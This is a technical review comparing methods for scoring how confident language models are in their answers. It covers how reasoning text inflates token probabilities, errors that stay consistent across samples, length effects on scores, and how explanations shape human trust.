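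In principle, the debate method uses the substance of the arguments, but its AUROC on open-ended questions was about the same as that of a single stated percentage. Wang and Zhang suggest that the debate often turns to secondary points, and that overconfidence in individual arguments makes the final score overconfident too.

### Rival answers without their explanations

SteerConf and DiNCo, which don't examine explanations, were among the best methods on open-ended questions. Wang and Zhang call them hybrids because each combines stated confidence with agreement between answers.

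DiNCo, short for "distractor-normalized coherence", treats stated confidence as relative. A confidence of 90% in one answer means little if the model also states 80% for an answer that contradicts it. The method works as follows:

1. The model lists several candidate answers and states a confidence in each. The one with the highest confidence, *y*, is the prediction.
2. An entailment classifier gives every rival two weights. The first is lower if other rivals mean the same thing, so that repeated wordings don't count twice. The second is higher if the rival contradicts *y*.
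3. The program divides the confidence in *y* by a total, which is the confidence in *y* plus the weighted confidence in the rivals. If the total is below 1, it divides by 1 instead.
4. The final score is the average of this result and the prediction's agreement with separately sampled answers.

In the bat-and-ball puzzle, suppose the model states confidences of 0.9 in "10 cents", 0.8 in "5 cents" and 0.7 in "$0.05". The last two are the same answer, so each gets a weight of one half. The total is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.35, or 1.65, and the adjusted confidence in "10 cents" is 0.9/1.65, or about 0.55. If two of five sampled answers are also "10 cents", the final score is the average of 0.55 and 0.40, or about 0.47.

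SteerConf asks the question under several prompts, which push the model towards more cautious or more confident statements. If *m* is the average of the stated confidences, *s* is their standard deviation and *a* is the share of prompts that produce the most common answer, the score is

m × 1 / (1 + s/m) × a

Suppose five prompts produce confidences of 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and four of the five answers agree. The average confidence is 0.77 and the standard deviation is 0.16. SteerConf multiplies the average by 0.83 to account for the spread and by 0.80 to account for the agreement, which gives a score of 0.51. It then uses the score to choose which prompt's answer to return.

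These multiplications can push scores too low. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini with SteerConf answered 96% of the questions correctly, but its expected calibration error was 0.44. Wang and Zhang think the model reacted too strongly to the most cautious prompt. SteerConf's ranking was much better than its calibration, so developers should rescale its scores on labelled answers before using them as probabilities.

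Pooled stated probabilities were about as good as either hybrid. The version with probabilities that sum to 1 had an average AUROC of 0.825, practically the same as SteerConf's. Like DiNCo, it makes the model consider rival answers. This partly supports the coverage argument that confidence should depend on how strong the alternatives are. But these methods use only the plausibility of each rival answer, so the results don't show that a score needs to take into account the reasons for each one.

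### Multiple choice is the best case

"Think Twice", which has the model justify every option first, had the highest average AUROC on TruthfulQA, at 0.858. It was also the most consistent across models, with results between 0.853 and 0.865.

The explanation score leads pooled probabilities for two candidates, which averaged 0.848, by only 0.010, and UF Calibration, which averaged 0.856, by only 0.002. With 500 questions per model, differences this small could easily be chance. UF Calibration doesn't use justifications. It multiplies a measure of agreement between samples by a measure of how firmly the model sticks to an option, which it tests by replacing options with "all other options are wrong" and asking again.

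"Think Twice" also changed the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 78% of the questions right when it answered normally but only 66% with all the justifications in its prompt. Wang and Zhang suggest that the justifications interfered with its choice. Extra mistakes like these can inflate AUROC, but they don't account for the lead of "Think Twice", since it still averaged 0.856 without DeepSeek, compared with 0.843 for pooled probabilities for two candidates.

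The lost accuracy still matters to a developer. One solution is to keep the model's normal answer and use the justifications only to score it, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments. Calibration is another reason for caution, because "Think Twice" had a worse average Brier score (0.168) than pooled probabilities that sum to 1 (0.129).

The scores that compare explanations did worst here. CoTA's AUROC of 0.502 is no better than guessing. For GPT-5-mini it was 0.450, so wrong answers tended to have slightly more consistent explanations than right ones. On TruthfulQA, a model may repeat a popular misconception with the same explanation every time. Semantic entropy, at 0.692, was also worse than a single stated percentage.

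### Small models with token probabilities

Ou and colleagues tested two explanation-based scores that Wang and Zhang did not. Topo-UQ measures the variance of distances between reasoning graphs, and CoT-UQ scores the important words in the reasoning. The tests used two small Qwen3 models and two small Llama 3.2 models, all prompted to reason before answering.

The tables below also include BSDetector and Deg. BSDetector combines agreement between samples with the model's own verdict of correct, incorrect or not sure. Deg is 1 minus the average entailment between sampled responses. If three of five responses mean one thing, the other two mean another, and the entailment classifier makes no mistakes, 13 of the 25 comparisons score 1 and the rest score 0, so Deg is 12/25, or 0.48.

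AUROC on TriviaQA was:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topo-UQ | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.302 | 0.350 |
| CoT-UQ, best of four versions | 0.545 | 0.560 | 0.531 | 0.498 |
| Sequence probability | 0.692 | 0.654 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| P(True) | 0.635 | 0.695 | 0.537 | 0.493 |
| Stated probability | 0.573 | 0.741 | 0.426 | 0.549 |
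| BSDetector | 0.655 | 0.773 | 0.541 | 0.529 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.806 | 0.862 | 0.776 | 0.827 |
| Deg | 0.844 | 0.882 | 0.812 | 0.856 |

On the maths problems in GSM8K, it was:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topo-UQ | 0.458 | 0.620 | 0.481 | 0.400 |
| CoT-UQ, best of four versions | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| Sequence probability | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.703 |
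| Length-normalised probability | 0.644 | 0.601 | 0.538 | 0.614 |
| P(True) | 0.691 | 0.715 | 0.516 | 0.435 |
| Stated probability | 0.575 | 0.727 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| BSDetector | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.715 | 0.890 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.609 | 0.693 |
| Deg | 0.884 | 0.872 | 0.670 | 0.822 |

The margins of error are mostly between 0.01 and 0.02, rising to about 0.03 for Llama-3.2-1B on maths. Sequence probability beat Topo-UQ and every version of CoT-UQ in all eight comparisons, and Deg beat them by much more. CoT-UQ never scored above 0.570, even with the advantage of having its best version chosen for each model.

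Several of Topo-UQ's results are well below 0.5, so the score may have run in the wrong direction. Another score in the benchmark, eccentricity, seems to have had its sign reversed, since its AUROC on TriviaQA was about 0.2, whereas Wang and Zhang found 0.72 to 0.81 on the same dataset with other models. Topo-UQ could have the same problem, or its variance could be falling as explanations become more different. Reversing Topo-UQ would make little difference to the verdict, because its TriviaQA results would rise to between 0.55 and 0.70, still far below Deg, and its result for Qwen3-4B on maths would drop to 0.38.

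Qwen3-1.7B got about 70% of the maths problems right, and the sequence probabilities used as a baseline had an expected calibration error of 0.694 and a Brier score of 0.689. A score of zero for every answer would have produced almost the same figures. Most likely, the token probabilities were multiplied over the whole response, including the reasoning, which would make the product depend heavily on length. If so, Topo-UQ and CoT-UQ did worse than something close to a length baseline, and this benchmark is little evidence of how well the probability of the final answer alone, read after the explanation, would perform. Becker and Soatto use that probability.

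Explanations may also partly account for Deg's success. Ou and colleagues conjecture that methods that compare responses improved under the reasoning prompt because they could detect differences in the reasoning as well as the answers. Comparing only the final answers would be a simple way to test this.

Testing on small models puts the explanation-based scores at a disadvantage. CoT-UQ and Topo-UQ both need a model that can follow complicated instructions, and even the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Da and colleagues tested had trouble producing usable graphs. Ou and colleagues tested a large model, DeepSeek-V3, but only without reasoning, so their results don't show how well either score would work on a more capable model.

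The third dataset, HumanEval, contains 164 programming problems. Most AUROC results on it were between 0.4 and 0.6, with margins of error of 0.04 to 0.05, so a developer can't reliably use them to choose one score over another for code.

### The case for probabilities alone

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) argue in *Probabilities Are All You Need* that estimating uncertainty requires neither explanations nor repeated comparisons of meaning. They estimate predictive entropy, the entropy over the answers a model might give, from only the *K* largest response probabilities. They adapt *K* to each case and filter out low probabilities. On three sets of free-form questions and several models, they report better results than methods that require more computation.

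The idea is plausible because a few large probabilities often show how concentrated the distribution is. If the two most likely answers have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, their terms in the entropy add up to 0.24. If the three most likely have 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the terms add up to 1.05. The rare answers add more in both cases, but probably not enough to make the first entropy larger than the second.

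Some of the results from Ou and colleagues also favour token probabilities. When Qwen3-4B answered TriviaQA questions without reasoning, the AUROC was 0.847 for sequence probability, 0.858 for P(True) and 0.757 for Deg. Short answers have few tokens, so length doesn't dominate the product of the token probabilities. But sequence probability didn't have a consistent advantage across models. It was about equal to Deg for Qwen3-1.7B (0.676 against 0.699) and far behind it for Llama-3.2-3B (0.597 against 0.836).

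Reasoning changed the ranking of the methods for Qwen3-4B. Sequence probability fell to 0.654 and Deg rose to 0.882, the best result in either setting. The two settings produce different answers, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, P(True) on a direct answer came within 0.024 of Deg with reasoning and needed much less computation. For a developer who runs an open model on short factual questions, P(True) is worth trying before building a system that scores explanations.

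Explanations and token probabilities can also be used together. Becker and Soatto's method and Yu and colleagues' method both measure token probabilities after an explanation, and both beat ordinary answer agreement in their authors' tests. Nguyen and colleagues show that probabilities can compete with sampled comparisons, but combining probabilities with explanations could still improve results.

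### Which score suits which task

For multiple-choice questions, a score should use the list of options. The simplest good method is to ask the model for probabilities over several options in five separate responses. "Think Twice" may improve the ranking slightly, and is worth the extra calls if a reviewer also wants to read the case for each option. Agreement between explanations is a poor choice here, especially when the questions involve common misconceptions.

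Explanation-based scores have little advantage on short factual answers. Pooled self-reports, DiNCo and SteerConf gave the best results across Wang and Zhang's four models. Comparing answers worked better for Ou and colleagues' small models, whose self-reports were often close to chance at predicting correctness. Model size probably explains much of this difference, so a developer should test both approaches on a few hundred labelled answers from the model they plan to use. Reasoning before answering can still help even if the score isn't computed from the reasoning.

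Explanations have the most to offer in mathematics, because the steps are explicit and an early error usually carries through to the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that PathWeight beat answer agreement on competition maths, and Yu and colleagues improved on eight-sample agreement by asking for the answer again after the reasoning. But Topo-UQ and CoT-UQ both failed on GSM8K, where BSDetector reached 0.93 for the better models without analysing individual steps. PathWeight and Yu and colleagues' method take into account which answer the reasoning supports, while Topo-UQ does not. A reasonable approach for a developer is to start with answer agreement and the model's own verdict, then check whether PathWeight or Yu and colleagues' method adds anything. Neither June benchmark tested those two methods on maths.

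Neither benchmark tested long text. A long response can contain both true and false statements, so the natural baseline is to score each claim separately. Wang and Zhang describe several methods that do this. SelfCheckGPT, for example, samples other responses to the same prompt and averages the probability that they contradict a given sentence. If four of five sampled biographies clearly contradict a stated birthplace and the fifth supports it, the sentence has an uncertainty of about 0.8. Another method builds a graph linking responses to the claims they support and assigns higher confidence to claims near its centre.

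An explanation-based score for long text would have to predict which claims are false better than these do. It would also need a clear boundary between answer and explanation, which is hard to draw in an essay or medical report that gives reasons for its conclusions throughout. A developer could ask for a separate justification of each claim and have a reviewer judge it, but each claim would add work, and neither benchmark provides evidence that the justifications would help.

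## When explanations give false confidence

A confidence score can rank answers well on average and still be high for one kind of mistake. This can happen because an explanation leaves out the real cause of an answer, but confidence can be just as misplaced when the explanation is faithful.

### An explanation makes its own conclusion more probable

Once a model has written "so the ball costs 10 cents", "10 cents" is by far the most likely answer. That answer's token probability then depends mostly on whether it fits the explanation, so a wrong answer usually gets a high probability when it follows a wrong explanation.

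Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested four open models with and without an instruction to reason first. They also compared one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, with a version trained to reason. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than a random one:

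| Questions | Sequence probability: no reasoning | Prompted | Trained | Answer agreement: no reasoning | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with diagrams | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| Expert-level exams | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Outside knowledge | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

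On the maths questions, accuracy rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with the instruction and 80% with the trained version. Sequence probability was a useful measure of uncertainty without reasoning, but it was useless by the time the trained version was used.

Higher confidence can harm the ranking because probabilities can't exceed 1. They can't all rise equally, so the probabilities of right and wrong answers end up close together near 1. A right answer at 0.90 and a wrong one at 0.60 might rise to 0.991 and 0.994, which puts the wrong answer ahead. That difference may only reflect how firmly each explanation states its conclusion.

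To test this account, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 responses to the outside-knowledge questions in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They masked every mention and remeasured the answer's probability. The ratio for sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On the maths questions, masking the answer raised the ratio only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning, probably because the last lines of a calculation still determine the result.

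The effect is extreme when a model answers repeatedly in the same conversation. On 200 of the maths questions, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about and answer each question several times, with all its earlier text still in the prompt. After one round, the log-probabilities of its answers were close to zero (probabilities close to 1). They report that the model was becoming more likely to repeat itself, not more accurate. A developer who asks a model to double-check its answer in the same conversation therefore learns little from a high probability on the second answer.

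Text-only models behave similarly. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the MMLU exam questions, once asking for a direct answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, every model assigned a higher average probability to the option it chose, and the increase was larger when that option was wrong. Expected calibration error rose for five models but fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

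Better accuracy can hide overconfidence in these averages, so Fu and colleagues also analyzed just the questions where a model chose the same option both ways, which holds accuracy constant. On those questions, calibration error rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

An explanation can raise a model's confidence in an answer even when it doesn't support that answer. Asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, one model described all four as symptoms in its reasoning, including bradycardia. It then chose bradycardia, the correct answer, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly.

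Answer agreement is largely unaffected by this failure because it compares conclusions from separate calls and doesn't use their probabilities. In tests by Welch and colleagues, reasoning improved how well agreement ranked answers for all four models on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, pet breeds, it made the ranking worse for every model. Reasoning improved agreement's calibration on all four datasets.

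Becker and Soatto's weighted average is partly vulnerable to false confidence from explanations. As the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options after each explanation approach 0 and 1, the average becomes a weighted vote, which ranked answers less well in their tests.

Yoon and colleagues found that a reasoning model's stated confidence became steadily better calibrated as its chain of thought went on. Welch and colleagues got mixed results with a P(True)-style question. On maths, its ratio rose from 0.473 without reasoning to 0.557 with the instruction to reason, but was 0.291 for the version trained to reason.

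A developer with access to token probabilities can check for this failure by scoring labelled answers twice, once with the explanation intact and once with its conclusion masked. If the masked scores are better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, the explanation was inflating the score. The simplest remedy is to estimate confidence from how often separate calls give the same answer. A reviewer model should also run in a new call and preferably see an argument for each rival answer.

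Developers who combine several scores should refit the combination when they turn reasoning on, because weights fitted with reasoning off could be wrong with it on. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted a weighted sum of six scores for Qwen3-8B, a single model that can run with or without reasoning. The answer's log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. The sign didn't change for the 32-billion-parameter model, and a negative weight in a combination doesn't prove that the score ranks answers backwards on its own.

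### The same mistake in every sample

Separate calls don't help when a model makes the same mistake in all of them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. In their tests, as Althoubi summarises them, an error counted as self-consistent when all 15 sampled answers were wrong and had the same meaning as the model's default answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on other errors.

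We should expect an AUROC below 0.5 here. These errors have zero entropy, so a right answer can at best tie with them, and it looks less certain whenever its samples vary. If the samples agree for 90% of the right answers, those answers tie with the errors. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.45.

Reasoning makes errors rarer but also more alike. Althoubi drew eight responses to each of 1,171 problems from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off, and measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a problem has *n* wrong responses and nₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the collision index is

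Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the probability that two wrong responses drawn at random give the same answer. For four wrong responses, three of which agree, it is 6/12, or 0.5. On competition maths, reasoning raised the average index from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger one. The average also rose for both models on the other four benchmarks.

The problems that a model still gets wrong with reasoning may be harder or more misleading, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both settings produced at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the responses were right fell from 0.369 to 0.136. A model that reasons therefore makes fewer errors, but those that remain are harder to detect by checking whether its responses agree.

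Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't solve this. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Weighting also can't help when the right answer doesn't appear in any of the samples.

High agreement between samples can also come from the order of the answer options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, with 50 per question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong in 48% of the cases where agreement was above 0.8, though this figure is approximate because exact model versions weren't logged. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement came from the options' positions rather than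 their content.

A developer can measure the problem by counting the errors on labelled questions where all the model's explanations lead to the same answer. Shuffling the answer options then shows how many of these errors depend on the options' order. Detecting the rest requires evidence from outside the model.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use other models for this. The MIT-led team computes three quantities from the similarity of responses, where 1 means the same meaning:

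self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own responses

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its responses and those of the other models

cross-model term = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

Suppose a model always answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle. One other model agrees, and three others always answer "5 cents". If different answers count as having zero similarity, self-disagreement is 0, and total uncertainty and the cross-model term are both 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Hamidieh and colleagues describe total uncertainty as the sum of the other two, but self-disagreement cancels out of that sum, so the final score is just the model's average disagreement with other models.

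In a test of five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, two responses from each model gave a better average AUROC on every task than ten responses from one model. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The cross-model term was most useful when a model showed little self-disagreement. Among the 5% of responses with the least self-disagreement, the term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

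Checking a model's answer against other models can expose an error only if the others make different mistakes. Hamidieh says in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies worked better than more complicated selection methods. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But models trained on similar text can share a misconception, and Ding found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would explain.

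The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, fit this worry. The gain was small, and when the developer kept the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy was lower with total uncertainty (73.0%) than with self-disagreement (75.0%). Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to questions with several valid answers, but shared misconceptions could have the same effect.

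Disagreement between models is a reason to check an answer, but often not to reject it. In an invented example, a model gives 100 unanimous answers, of which 90 are right. A second model agrees with 72 of the right answers and repeats one of the ten errors. About 99% of the 73 shared answers are right, and the first model is still right on 18 of the 27 where they disagree. A reviewer could compare the two explanations for each of those 27 to see where they diverge. The second model must write its explanation without seeing the first, or the first explanation will again make its own conclusion more probable.

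### Scores that mostly measure length

Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning, so any score that falls as the text gets longer will predict mistakes, even if its designer meant it to measure something else.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found this in DeepConf, a method for picking out good chains of thought. DeepConf measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token, averages this over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and uses the lowest average as the score. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 chains for each of 500 maths problems, 200 from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K. Mallappa calculated AUROC within each problem, so differences in difficulty between problems couldn't affect it:

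| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length did better than DeepConf on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from the scores and from the logarithm of the lengths, fitted a straight line predicting one from the other, and ranked the chains by what the line left unexplained. This ranking was close to chance. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong chains, so a modest signal could remain there (the 95% interval runs from 0.372 to 0.607). The GSM8K result uses 96 problems and is more precise.

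DeepConf uses the lowest average confidence in a chain, so a longer chain has more chances to score low. Similarly, the lowest of two dice averages 2.5, while the lowest of ten averages 1.2. Confidence drifts slowly from token to token, so it can stay low across a whole 2,048-token window. If it varied independently, averaging over that many tokens would nearly remove the effect of length.

Many explanation-based scores could have the same weakness. Suppose a reviewer model checks each step and passes 98% of correct steps, and the score is high only if every step passes. A correct five-step explanation would pass about 90% of the time, but a correct 30-step explanation would pass only about 55% of the time. Topo-UQ's graph distances and PathWeight also depend on the number of steps.

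Counting hedges has this problem too. In Althoubi's tests with Qwen3-8B on competition maths, the number of expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 when the effect of length was removed.

The length of a model's reasoning can still be a good confidence score on its own. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested six reasoning models on ten datasets with three ways of asking for confidence. On average, the AUROC for length was within 0.02 or 0.03 of the AUROC for stated confidence. They then put both scores on a common scale and added them. For the four larger models, the sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 cases. The sum can be calculated without labelled answers.

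Devic and colleagues found that response length became useful for estimating uncertainty only after models were trained to reason, and concluded that this training changes how length relates to accuracy. Althoubi found no such difference on competition maths, where length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four non-reasoning models. The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of questions. Devic and colleagues mostly used knowledge questions, which models without reasoning training answer at similar lengths. Maths solutions vary a great deal in length with or without that training.

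Length also transfers badly between benchmarks. When Althoubi moved from competition maths to other benchmarks, length's AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, the largest or nearly the largest drop of any score for each of the eight models. A developer would also have to recalibrate the score after changing the reasoning effort or asking for shorter explanations.

Anyone who proposes an explanation-based score should therefore report its AUROC after controlling for length, as well as the token-count baseline. A simpler check is to compare answers of similar length. Both checks should exclude responses cut off at a token limit, since these are long and have no answer. If a judge labels the answers and rejects correct ones more often when the response is long, length will look like a better predictor of correctness than it is, because it also predicts the judge's mistakes.

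Some scores do seem to reflect more than length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) combines token entropy with directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to words for doubt. The paper reports that this score beat established baselines on three reasoning models and four benchmarks, including when controlling for length. However, the score requires access to the model's weights.

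Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network on the sequence of token confidences from the same distilled model that Mallappa used. The network separated correct chains from incorrect ones even when its input was always the last 2,048 values of a chain. The pattern of confidence may hold information that DeepConf's minimum misses, although chain length could still affect the result if very long chains end differently from shorter ones.

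A developer who has only the text can use a ratio instead of a count. *SELFDOUBT* uses the ratio between hedging and explicit self-checking in a chain of thought. Both tend to increase with length, so dividing one by the other should cancel part of the effect. The developer still needs to check whether the ratio varies with length, because it can also change systematically as reasoning gets longer.

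### Different explanations that are all correct

A score that compares explanations can also overestimate uncertainty by counting harmless differences between them as doubt. Proofs are the clearest case. The question already states the conclusion, so every attempt ends the same way, answer agreement is always 1, and only the content of the proof can vary.

Suppose a model has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number *n*. It might write either of these proofs:

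| Proof by factoring | Proof by cases |
|---|---|
| n² + n = n(n + 1). | If *n* is even, n² and *n* are both even, so their sum is even. |
| *n* and n + 1 are consecutive, so one of them is even. | If *n* is odd, n² and *n* are both odd, so their sum is even. |
| So n² + n is even. | So n² + n is even. |

Both proofs are correct, but like the two methods for the train journey, they would probably match only in their last lines, giving a step agreement of 0.33. If the model wrote the first proof three times and the second twice, grouping the samples by method would give an entropy of 0.67, the same as in the bat-and-ball example, where two of the five answers were wrong.

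Suppose the model writes twice that the expression equals 2, 6 and 12 for the first three numbers and must therefore always be even. Three examples don't prove a claim about every number. But the two copies have a step agreement of 1, so the score is higher for this repeated bad argument than for two independent good ones. It should be lower, because a second sound method is additional evidence that the conclusion is true.

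Hamidieh and colleagues observed the same problem across tasks. Their cross-model term worked best where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly, as in translation and CoQA, and worst on news summaries, which can be good in many different ways. Across the datasets, its AUROC correlated with the overlap between the models' correct responses (0.72). The size of that correlation is uncertain because there were only about ten datasets, but a positive correlation makes sense.

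A developer can test a confidence score based on comparing explanations by running it on pairs of explanations that experts consider correct, such as alternative textbook proofs. If the score falls as far for these pairs as it does for a right and a wrong explanation, it doesn't distinguish harmless variety from uncertainty.

The remedy is to lower confidence when two explanations can't both be true, rather than whenever they differ. The two readings of the hotel question should count as doubt because they give incompatible answers, but the two proofs are compatible and should count as support. Checking for contradiction won't catch the error in the argument from three examples, since its statements are all true. For proofs, a reviewer also has to check whether each step follows from the ones before it.

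### How explanations affect the people who read them

An accurate confidence score may not help a user who sees only the explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for exam questions, and from GPT-4o for trivia questions.

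With ordinary explanations, the participants' estimates had an average AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model. The models' token-probability scores, which the participants didn't see, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Most of the useful information in those probabilities was therefore missing from the explanations. On the exam questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

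In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Each began with a sentence stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some explanations ended there, while others were short or long. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People trusted short explanations more than the single sentence, and long ones most. But the extra text didn't help them recognise mistakes. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the sentence.

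Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust answers more when the explanations are longer, but reasoning models are more often wrong when their chains of thought are longer. If a system shows users explanations that lengthen with the reasoning, users could trust its answers most when they are least likely to be right. How often this happens is unknown, because the study set explanation length through the prompt and didn't test reasoning models. A developer can find out by showing people right and wrong answers with long, short and no explanations, and comparing how much they trust each.

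The opening phrase strongly affected trust, so matching it to the model's confidence might help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's token-probability score. For all three models, participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer could also match the phrase to an explanation-based score, provided the score avoids the failures above. If the score is wrongly high, the phrase will make readers overconfident too.

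On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. Matching the phrase to the score improved their estimates but didn't make their choices more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find the right one. A system that warns such users also needs to send the question to someone who can answer it.
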